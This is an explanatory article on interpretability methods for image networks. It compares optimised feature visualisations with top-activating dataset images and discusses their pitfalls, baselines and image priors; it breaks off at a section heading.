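# Synthetic feature visualisation compared with top-activating dataset images

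## Two ways to find out what a unit responds to

Synthetic feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and has a computer make an image that produces a strong response in that part. A simpler method is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones that produce the strongest response. Both methods give a person images to look at instead of a table of weights. They sometimes suggest different answers about what the part responds to, and neither is reliably right.

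### From pixels to activations

Much of the work on this question has used a single network, now usually called InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) called GoogLeNet. It won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, where the five top predictions from seven copies combined included the right label for all but 6.67% of the test photographs. It has only about 6.8 million weights, which is tiny by present standards, but it remains useful because researchers know it so well.

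Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. This operation, called a convolution, gives a 112-by-112 grid of numbers for each filter. The numbers are high where the image matches the filter's weights, for instance at an edge of a certain angle. The next layer runs its own filters over those 64 grids instead of over pixels, and so on through 22 layers. The grids shrink from layer to layer, so a single number deep in the network depends on a large patch of the image. The last layer produces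 1,000 scores, one for each class of object, which a final step converts to probabilities.

Each number in a grid is the *activation* of a *neuron*, which is one filter at one position. All the neurons that share a filter form a *channel*. Layer 3b, for example, has 480 channels of 28 by 28 neurons, and 3b:379 means channel 379 in that layer. Because the neurons in a channel respond to the same pattern in different places, many papers treat the channel as one thing and call it a neuron too.

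A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If $a_1, \dots, a_{480}$ are the activations of the 480 channels at some position, then a direction with weights $v_1, \dots, v_{480}$ has the activation $v_1 a_1 + \dots + v_{480} a_{480}$. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) summed a neuron that responded to black-and-white images and one that responded to mosaics, and the image they made for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic. Here, *unit* means any part of a network whose response someone wants to study, whether a neuron, a channel, a direction or a learned feature (defined below).

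Training adjusts the weights until the network labels photographs correctly, and what unit 3b:379 responds to is a by-product that nobody chose. First-layer weights apply to pixels, so a researcher can print a filter's weights as a small image. Deeper weights apply to other activations, and most people can't interpret an image of them. A unit's response is a function of 150,528 input numbers, but working out that function from the weights is slow even where it is possible, so it is much easier to start with a picture of something that raises the activation.

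The photographs usually come from ImageNet. Since 2012, the training set for the ImageNet contest has contained 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers collected candidate images by entering class names and synonyms, in several languages, into image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each image showed the object. The labels are good, and a manual check of 1,500 test images found five errors. But the classes are skewed towards dogs, because in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The set now has 120 breeds, so networks trained on it develop many units for snouts and fur. Researchers often search these same photographs to find out what a unit responds to, so the quirks of the collection affect both the network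 and the evidence about it.

### One unit through both methods

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined channel 3b:379 thoroughly, which makes it a good test case. To study the channel by search, a researcher runs the network on every image in a *probing dataset*, records the channel's activation on each, and looks at the *top-activating images*, often just the top nine. For 3b:379, these contain curves at one particular orientation, and many are pictures of clocks. Someone who saw only these images could reasonably conclude that the channel responds to clocks, because an activation is a single number for a whole patch of image and doesn't show which part of the patch caused it.

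*Activation maximisation* starts from random noise instead. Every step from pixels to activation is ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can calculate, for each pixel, how a small change would affect the activation. It nudges all the pixels in the direction that helps and repeats this many times, leaving the network's weights alone:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

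Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. Researchers therefore add an *image prior*, which is anything that keeps the result looking like a plausible picture, from a penalty on roughness to a full generative model. The procedure builds an *optimised image* by changing pixels or their frequency components. A *generated image* comes from a generative model that the researcher steers towards high activation. The term *synthetic image* covers both.

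Cammarata and colleagues' visualisations of 3b:379 showed curves every time, even when they changed the objective to reward several images for differing from one another. This counts heavily against the clock hypothesis. They also fed the network drawings of plain curves, and the best of these raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average, so a curve alone is enough to activate it.

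Photographs can also correct the impression given by a synthetic image. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised an image for channel 4a:143, they got something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A set of varied optimised images included some without eyes, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

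*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains why the two methods belong together. It argues that everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, so the image establishes a causal link. Photographs then test how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. The causal argument seems right when only the activation shapes the image, but in practice the image prior shapes it too, and a strong prior can make it hard to tell which details came from the unit. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges this and adds that optimising for variety can also introduce irrelevant details such as eyes.

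Both methods also usually show only what activates a unit most strongly. Channel 3b:379 is active in just 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. An image that drives the channel as high as possible might therefore be a poor guide to what it responds to at lower levels. To check this, Cammarata and colleagues labelled by hand more than 800 image patches sampled across the range of activations, and concluded that the channel responded to curves at lower levels too.

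### Units with more than one kind of image

Units that respond to curves are an easy case because one picture is almost enough to show what they respond to. Channel 5a:9 is harder because it responds to balls, which can be described in one word but look quite different from sport to sport. Each kind of image that activates the same unit is called a *facet* of that unit.

No single word covers what unit 4e:55 responds to. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They rejected the idea that a subtle shared feature might explain this, because the optimised images contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A unit like this, which responds strongly to things that seem unrelated, is *polysemantic*. The boundary between a polysemantic unit and one with several facets depends on a person's judgement of what counts as related.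 A unit that responds to human faces and lion faces could be classed as either, at least until someone works out what the two have in common.

The leading explanation for why training would produce this is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Olah and colleagues give the example of a channel in layer 4c of InceptionV1 that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no equally clean car channel, and the information about cars is spread over a number of channels that mainly respond to dogs. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, because later layers can still distinguish the two from the overall pattern. The arrangement is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles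 to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

If concepts correspond to directions and not to single neurons, then researchers need some way to find the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum

$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions, usually many more of them than the layer has channels, and only a few of the $f_i$ differ from zero for any one image. Each $f_i$ is the activation of a learned feature. Suppose an SAE works as intended on layer 4e. A photograph of a cat would then activate a cat-face feature and leave a separate car-front feature at zero, although both kinds of photograph activate channel 4e:55. An SAE supplies features without names, so someone still has to find out what each one responds to, and the same two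 methods apply.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of characterising a cell by what excites it comes from neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Later experimenters found cells that responded to faces or to particular celebrities, such as Halle Berry.

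Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered picking out the training samples that activate a unit most, but noted that one then has to decide how many to keep, how to combine them and which part of each sample matters. They saw no need to restrict the search to existing samples, so they looked for whatever input of a fixed overall size (norm) gave the highest activation. Their networks had learned from handwritten digits and from patches of natural images 12 pixels across. To their surprise, nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. This agreement was encouraging, but it doesn't show that a unit has only one facet, because Nguyen and colleagues report that different starting points often converge on similar images even for units with several.

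Two papers from late 2013 applied both approaches to networks trained on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, collected the nine strongest activations for each channel and traced each one back through the layers to the pixels that had produced it. For one channel, the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the tracing pointed to the grass in the background. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, optimised images to raise the score of a whole class, which they said no one had done before for an ImageNet classifier. Each image combined different aspects of the class's appearance.

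These pictures reached a wider public in June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) published *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. They turned noise into images of bananas, which worked badly unless they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, and they guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. This was an early case of an optimised image exposing a flaw in what a network had learned. They also started from ordinary photographs and strengthened whatever a chosen layer already responded to, which turned clouds that looked slightly like birds into detailed birds. Two weeks later they released the code as *DeepDream* (2015). The code started what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) calls a small art movement, while the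 research continued towards images of individual neurons.

### What a picture of a unit has to show

The *faithfulness* of a picture or explanation is how well it reflects what a unit responds to. A picture, whether found in a dataset or synthesised, can fall short in two ways. It may show something that only tends to accompany what drives the unit, such as a clock when the unit responds to curves. It may also show only part of what drives the unit. A picture of a cat's face could be accurate for unit 4e:55 and still leave out the cars that also activate it.

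Even an image that strongly activates a unit may mislead people about what the unit responds to. Cammarata and colleagues caution that reading optimised images takes some skill and that newcomers may find them disorienting. The first image for 4a:143 activates the channel strongly, but the eyes in it would lead most people to expect a channel for dogs' heads. Only experiments with people can establish how often each kind of image leads them to the wrong conclusion.

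## How top-activating images are collected and what they leave out

Searching a probing dataset for a unit's top-activating images is simple, but the results depend on several choices. Even with good choices, the top images leave out a lot about the unit.

### The search

The probing dataset is often ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs. A channel produces a grid of activations for each photograph, so the researcher reduces each grid to a single number, usually its maximum or mean, before ranking the photographs.

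Ranking images by a channel's maximum activation can give very different results from ranking them by its mean. Suppose one photograph contains a small, near-perfect match that gives one of the 784 neurons in a layer 3b channel an activation of 40 and leaves the rest at zero. Another contains a weak match everywhere and gives every neuron an activation of 5. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum (40 against 5), but the second ranks higher by mean (5 against about 0.05). So the mean favours textures and large objects, while the maximum favours small things that match well.

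Several studies rank images by a neuron's mean activation. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averaged each neuron's activation over all patches of an image, ranked 50,000 images by that average and kept the top 20. Keeping nine images is more traditional, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may reflect only one facet of the unit. Some researchers instead sample from all the images whose activation is above a threshold. Most of these images tend to be only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change many of the examples, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

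The last step is to crop each image to the region that could have affected the activation, which is larger for deeper layers. If the researcher ranked images by maximum activation, the crop is centred on the position of the most active neuron. Cropping works less well for vision transformers, newer networks that divide an image into patches and pass information among all of them, because the activation at one patch can depend on any part of the image. Researchers can instead keep the whole image and mark where the unit was active. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* pairs each image with a heatmap, and *NeuronEye* (2026) masks the regions where the unit is inactive. Both methods show where the unit was active, but the part of the image that caused the activation may be elsewhere.

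### Weaker activations

The top images cover a tiny part of a unit's working life. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how tiny. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and switched off one channel at a time by setting its activation to zero. For each validation photograph, they recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and combined the two changes into a single effect $I(x)$. If $x_{(1)}, x_{(2)}, \dots, x_{(N)}$ are the photographs in descending order of activation, then the top fraction $\beta$ accounts for this share of the channel's total effect:

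$$T(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

If all photographs mattered equally, $T(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The table shows the average results.

| Photographs included | First layer | Last stage | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
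| Top half | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 photographs matters about nine times as much as an average one, so it makes sense to look at them first. But there are far too few of them to account for what the channel does. The measure probably exaggerates somewhat how much they leave out, because it adds up absolute values and so counts every slight change. Some of the remaining effect may consist of small changes that follow no describable pattern.

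In at least some channels, though, the weaker activations do follow a pattern, but a different one from the strongest activations. Channel 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only the top nine images would not learn about the dogs. Channel 140 changes less, responding to birds throughout but to different kinds of bird at different levels.

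The obvious remedy is to show images from the whole range of activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) divided the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and picked random examples from each. This is sensible because weak activations are so common that a plain random sample would contain almost nothing else. But showing the same number of images per interval hides how common each activation level is, so the images need a histogram alongside.

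Some units also respond to things by becoming less active. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studied neurons in monkey visual cortex, many of which fire at a substantial rate by default and less for particular images. The study used a "digital twin", a model that predicts a neuron's response, to search 1.2 million ImageNet images for those that activate each neuron most and least. The top images alone would not show what makes these neurons less active.

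Looking at the least activating images doesn't work directly for a channel that replaces negative totals with zero, because a huge number of images tie at zero and any selection from them is arbitrary. A researcher can avoid the tie by recording the totals before the network replaces the negative ones. Many directions can take negative values, and their least activating images are as easy to inspect as their most activating ones.

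### Things that appear together

Showing images from more of a unit's activation range doesn't reveal which part of an image the unit responded to. Suppose the unit responds to wheels, and 95% of photographs of wheels also show a road. If the top nine images are independent draws from the photographs of wheels, all nine show a road with probability $0.95^9$, or about 63%. When they do, a person looking at them can't tell whether the unit responds to the wheel, the road, or only to both together.

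Looking further down the ranking helps a bit. With 50 images, the probability that all show a road falls to about 8%, and a single strong activation for a wheel without a road shows that the unit can activate strongly without one. But if 99.9% of wheel photographs showed a road, all 50 images would show one about 95% of the time. Real top images may also be more alike than independent draws, which would make exceptions harder to find.

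It is more efficient to make images of a wheel without a road. The simplest way is to cut out the wheel, place it on a plain background and run the network again. If the activation stays high, the unit can respond strongly without the road. A drop is harder to interpret, because cutting out the wheel may have changed its size or given it an unnatural outline.

Masking covers part of a photograph and leaves the rest in place. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a patch of an image, such as a dog's head, and looked at how the unit's activation changed. For the wheel unit, a researcher would cover the wheel in one copy and the road in another. If the unit stops activating only when the wheel is covered, it responds to wheels, but if it stops in both cases, it probably depends on the combination.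 A grey square adds edges and corners that may affect the activation, so the researcher should also try the same square on an unrelated part of the picture.

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used an image-to-image model to remove the object named in a unit's label, then measured how far the activation dropped. This is a fairer test than covering the object with a grey square, because the edited photograph can look natural. But the editing model may also alter shadows or nearby objects, so removing something irrelevant from the same photograph is a useful comparison.

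A heatmap can't replace these tests. It may be brightest over the wheel even if the unit only activates when there is a road next to the wheel. It also can't separate the effects of two properties of the same patch, such as the wheel's shape and colour.

### Dependence on the dataset

A researcher can only edit the images that the search found, and a different dataset might have produced very different ones. The best-known demonstration of this used text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that converts each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave the highest values, as one would with images.

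Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set by itself would have been convincing evidence that the neuron responded to that one pattern. Across 25 randomly chosen neurons and four corpora, researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

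The proposed explanation for these differences between corpora is geometric. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the four corpora occupy regions separate enough that a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The top sentences for any direction are the points furthest along it, so they tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. In another corpus, the furthest points lie in a different neighbourhood and share something else, so neither pattern necessarily describes what the direction does in general.

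Word counts support this. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups. It did so within a single corpus for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but in all four corpora for only 1.9%. So BERT seems to have some directions with a consistent meaning, but most trends found in one corpus don't hold in the others.

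Bolukbasi and colleagues tested one language model, mainly at its final layer, and left images to future work. But the same thing could easily happen with images, because a photograph collection also covers only a small part of what is possible. ImageNet contains so many dogs that a unit that responds to a certain texture is likely to have top images full of dogs, while top images drawn from street scenes or medical scans might suggest something quite different.

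A dataset can also lack the right pictures. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) searched a dataset of simple shapes for images that activated neurons in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Some neurons clearly responded to a particular feature of the shapes. Others had top images with no visible pattern, and the study suggests that the features they respond to were probably rare or absent in the dataset. This seems plausible, but neurons that respond to no simple feature would give the same result, and only a search of other images could distinguish the two explanations. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a more misleading case. An ImageNet class gave a neuron the label "pool table", but when they tried new labels on generated images, they found that weightlifting activated it more strongly. The worst case is a planted trigger that appears in none of the probing images.

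Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the search on several datasets. If the pattern changes, the first interpretation was too narrow or wrong. A pattern that stays the same is decent evidence for the interpretation, provided that the datasets differ more than, say, two collections of holiday photographs.

### New examples of the same thing

Top-activating images can't show the cases in which a unit should have been active but wasn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds to pets, so it is active for the dogs and the cat. Someone who checks descriptions against only those three pictures will give "animal" the same full marks as "pet", because all three show animals. The mistake is visible only in the other three pictures, which show animals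 but don't activate the unit.

A better score counts both the pictures that activate the unit without showing the concept and those that show the concept without activating the unit. One such score divides the number of pictures that do both by the number that do either. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" scores 0.67 because it leaves out the cat, and "animal" scores 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by randomly removing half of the correct concept labels or by adding extra ones. A useful score should fall after either change, but only five passed both tests. Scores that used only highly activating inputs failed, as did those that used a mixture of top and random inputs, which is common in practice.

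In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) counted the missed cases directly for SAE features, also using text. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and measured how many of these activated the feature too. They didn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't cause a low score.

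Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, most were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) were not, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Poorly made passages don't seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

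Larger SAEs were less reliable, with average reliability of 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause of such gaps is that training rewards an SAE for keeping few features active at once. A mathematics feature may therefore stay at zero on a passage about algebra if a more specific algebra feature is already active. The mathematics feature's top examples would still look coherent and would not reveal the gap. The true rate of unreliable features may well be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

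In image models, researchers can test a unit's label by generating pictures of the thing it names and checking how often these activate the unit more than control images do, where 50% is chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran this test on labels from CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that matches descriptions to a unit's top images. The labels scored 87% for ResNet-50 and about 75% for two vision transformers. Their own method, which tries out labels on generated images and keeps the best, averaged 95% across all the networks they tested. This is an improvement, but the measure failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so a high score doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow or too broad.

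Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested descriptions of SAE features in vision networks more strictly. They took the top ten images for each feature, divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the images, and it wrote a description of the feature. Using only this description and each square's caption, it then predicted the activation of every square in the other five top images and in five random ones.

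The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE type, network and dataset. These scores are low, especially as half of the test images came from the top of the ranking. It isn't clear how much the features themselves caused the low scores, because a caption loses much of what is in a picture and many of the resulting descriptions were generic. A small survey covering two features suggested that people also found the task hard, as they scored lower on average than the language model.

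### Random baselines

A set of top images may look coherent but be no more coherent than expected by chance. The result depends on what the researcher compares the set with, and the right comparison depends on the claim.

If the claim is only that the images have something in common, the baseline is a random set of images from the same dataset. People are good at seeing patterns, so raters should not know which sets are random. In the BERT study, both raters found a pattern in 14% of random sets of ten sentences and in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, so the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real.

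Showing that a unit is special requires a different baseline, such as random directions in the same layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sampled these, and both raters found patterns in 82% of them. Similarly, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that in image networks, the top images for random directions looked about as coherent as those for single units. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do. Coherent top images are weak evidence that a network uses a particular direction to represent something, because a layer that places similar images close together will produce them for many directions.

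Similarity among top-activating images is easier to check with a number than by eye. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores a direction by the average similarity between pairs of its top images. The same calculation works for a neuron, a learned feature or a random direction, so a researcher can see whether a unit's score stands out from those of several hundred random directions.

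To claim that a feature reflects something the network learned, one needs an untrained network as a baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the most careful version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. They then had a language model describe each feature from its examples, and tested how well the descriptions identified the text that activated the feature.

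In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave the model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. This suggests that much of the apparent interpretability comes from the structure of the text, which even a random network partly preserves. However, features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few specific words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. In an image network, the equivalent of a single-word feature might be one that responds to one colour or simple texture. Its top images would look coherent but reveal almost nothing about what the network had learned.

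A fourth kind of baseline tests the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs random directions and restricted how far training could move them. On a language model, descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87 for accuracy, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. This baseline was only partly random, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the SAE could learn when each feature should be active. When the researchers fixed the activation patterns at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. A high score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions, though this doesn't mean that its features are meaningless.

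The same researchers made a smaller comparison on images, using CLIP, between trained SAEs and SAEs with random weights. They displayed images from four points in each feature's activation range, not just the top. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearly more coherent than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp. The researchers inspected the images by eye and didn't score them, so the comparison doesn't measure how large the advantage is.

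When a program writes and tests the descriptions, the baseline should break the link between description and image. Chiaburu and colleagues did this by shuffling the captions among the squares. The average correlation fell from 0.35 to about zero, so their scores, though low, did reflect a link between the captions and the images. Both sides of any of these comparisons should use the same dataset, number of images and raters. Korznikov and colleagues also advise repeating the comparison with several random starting points and reporting the gap on each measure separately, because an SAE can beat its baseline clearly on one measure and barely on another.

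## How an image is optimised to activate a unit

A search can only rank images that already exist. Activation maximisation works backwards from a unit to an image, and in its general form it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, s(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, which for InceptionV1 consists of 150,528 numbers. The score $s(x)$ is usually the unit's activation. The term $R(x)$ penalises images that don't look like plausible pictures, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation to trade for plausibility. The image $x^*$ maximises the whole bracketed expression.

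The loop works as before, usually starting from random noise, but each step, of size $\epsilon$, now takes the penalty into account as well as the score:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial s(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \lambda \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t} \right)$$

The optimisation loop stops after a fixed number of steps or once the activation passes a threshold. Because it only makes small moves uphill, it ends near a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. The image prior can be a penalty or, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, an operation such as a slight blur applied to the image at every step. The operation doesn't need a usable derivative.

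### Choosing a target

The score can be almost any number that the network calculates, and the choice affects what the image looks like.

| Target | Score $s(x)$ | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Activation at one position | The pattern appears in the patch that the neuron depends on |
| Channel | Sum or mean over all positions | The pattern tends to repeat across the image |
| Whole layer | Sum of squared activations | Whatever the layer already responds to gets stronger, as in DeepDream |
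| Class | Class score before conversion to a probability | Features of the class appear, often several times |
| Direction | Weighted sum of activations | Patterns from several channels combine |

Optimising an image for a class tends to work better when the target is the class's raw score rather than the probability that the network reports. The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose there are three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 1. The first has a probability of 58%. If the other two scores fall to −3, its probability rises to 99% although its own score hasn't changed, so the image may show no more of the class than before. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from raw scores but leaves open whether this is the reason, since the softmax may instead be harder to optimise through.

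Maximising the probability still has the advantage of favouring whatever distinguishes a class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the score of "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

A researcher can also optimise an image to reproduce a given set of activations instead of maximising a single activation. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) did this with transformers trained on tissue samples, to map how the networks organised what they had learned. It also optimised images for class scores in the usual way.

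### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without a prior, the loop usually produces something that looks like static. A linear unit shows why. Let $s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots$, with one weight for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. The values run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every value that has a negative one. This is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The activation rises by

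$$\frac{1}{255} \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{150{,}528 \times 0.01}{255} \approx 5.9,$$

and the image looks almost exactly the same.

The gain depends on moving each value in the right direction, which the gradient supplies for every value at once. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the activation would typically change by only about 0.015. Gaining the same 5.9 from a visible change confined to a patch of 30 by 30 pixels would require moving every value in the patch by about 0.22, which is 56 times as far. Tiny changes across the whole image are therefore an easier way to raise the activation, and nothing in the objective rules them out.

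Real networks aren't linear, but they behave roughly linearly for small enough changes. The same arithmetic explains adversarial examples, which are photographs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues mention a school bus that a network labelled an ostrich.

Some of the noise has a regular pattern because of how the network is built. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so pixels along a row alternate between lying under four filter positions and three. In two dimensions, some pixels affect 16 positions and others only nine, so the gradient tends to be larger for some pixels than for their neighbours. *Feature Visualization* identifies this kind of stepping, along with pooling (which merges neighbouring values), as an important source of the checkerboard patterns in unconstrained images, but doesn't present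 this as a complete explanation.

### Smoothness penalties

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual measure is total variation:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

If the pixels of a grey 224 by 224 image are made alternately 1/255 lighter and darker in a checkerboard, the pattern is too faint to notice, but its total variation is about 780. A sharp edge between black and white, running from top to bottom, has a total variation of only 224. The penalty therefore suppresses faint noise and mostly preserves bold outlines.

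However, the total variation penalty also suppresses fine detail. Black and white stripes two pixels wide have a total variation of about 25,000. If a unit responds to fine stripes or short fur, the penalty discourages the pattern the image should show. Blurring the image at each step has the same drawback, because it acts as a penalty that is larger for finer detail. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but mostly preserves its edges, is slightly better.

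### Random shifts and rotations

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that the loop maximises the average activation over many such transformations. If neighbouring pixels in the linear example have unrelated weights, shifting the noise by one pixel pairs every change with the wrong weight, and the gain drops from 5.9 to around 0.015. The same shift barely reduces the activation produced by a picture of a wheel.

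*Feature Visualization* transforms the image at each of 2,560 optimisation steps. It adds a 16-pixel border, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and removes the border.

The prior is that the unit tolerates such changes. This is reasonable for a unit that responds to wheels, but it could mislead for a unit that depends on exact alignment, because the image would leave out precise patterns that matter to that unit.

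### Optimising in frequency space

An image is also a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and angles. The Fourier transform calculates two numbers for each wave: its magnitude, or how strong it is, and its phase, or where its stripes fall. In photographs, broad waves are much stronger than fine ones. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises the waves instead of the pixels:

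$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The loop adjusts $z$, a list of numbers describing the waves. The operation $\odot$ multiplies $z$ entry by entry by the scaling factors $w$, which are larger for broad waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result into pixels. A step of a given size therefore changes the overall layout much more than the fine detail. The method also separates the colours, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together.

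Optimising in frequency space changes which peaks the loop is likely to reach but, unlike a penalty, doesn't change which images are peaks. It's unclear whether it acts as a prior or just speeds up the optimisation. The images in *Feature Visualization* kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the loop may not have finished. But optimising in frequency space seemed to reduce the noise even without any other remedy.

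The combination of frequency space and random transformations is still in use. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applied it to SAE features in a network that analyses pictures of patients' neurons, and added a penalty on bright pixels to encourage dark backgrounds. This suits the subject, but it means that a dark background in an optimised image is not evidence that the feature responds to darkness. Zhou and colleagues criticise hand-designed priors in general because each one may introduce a bias from outside the network.

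### MACO: a fixed amount of detail

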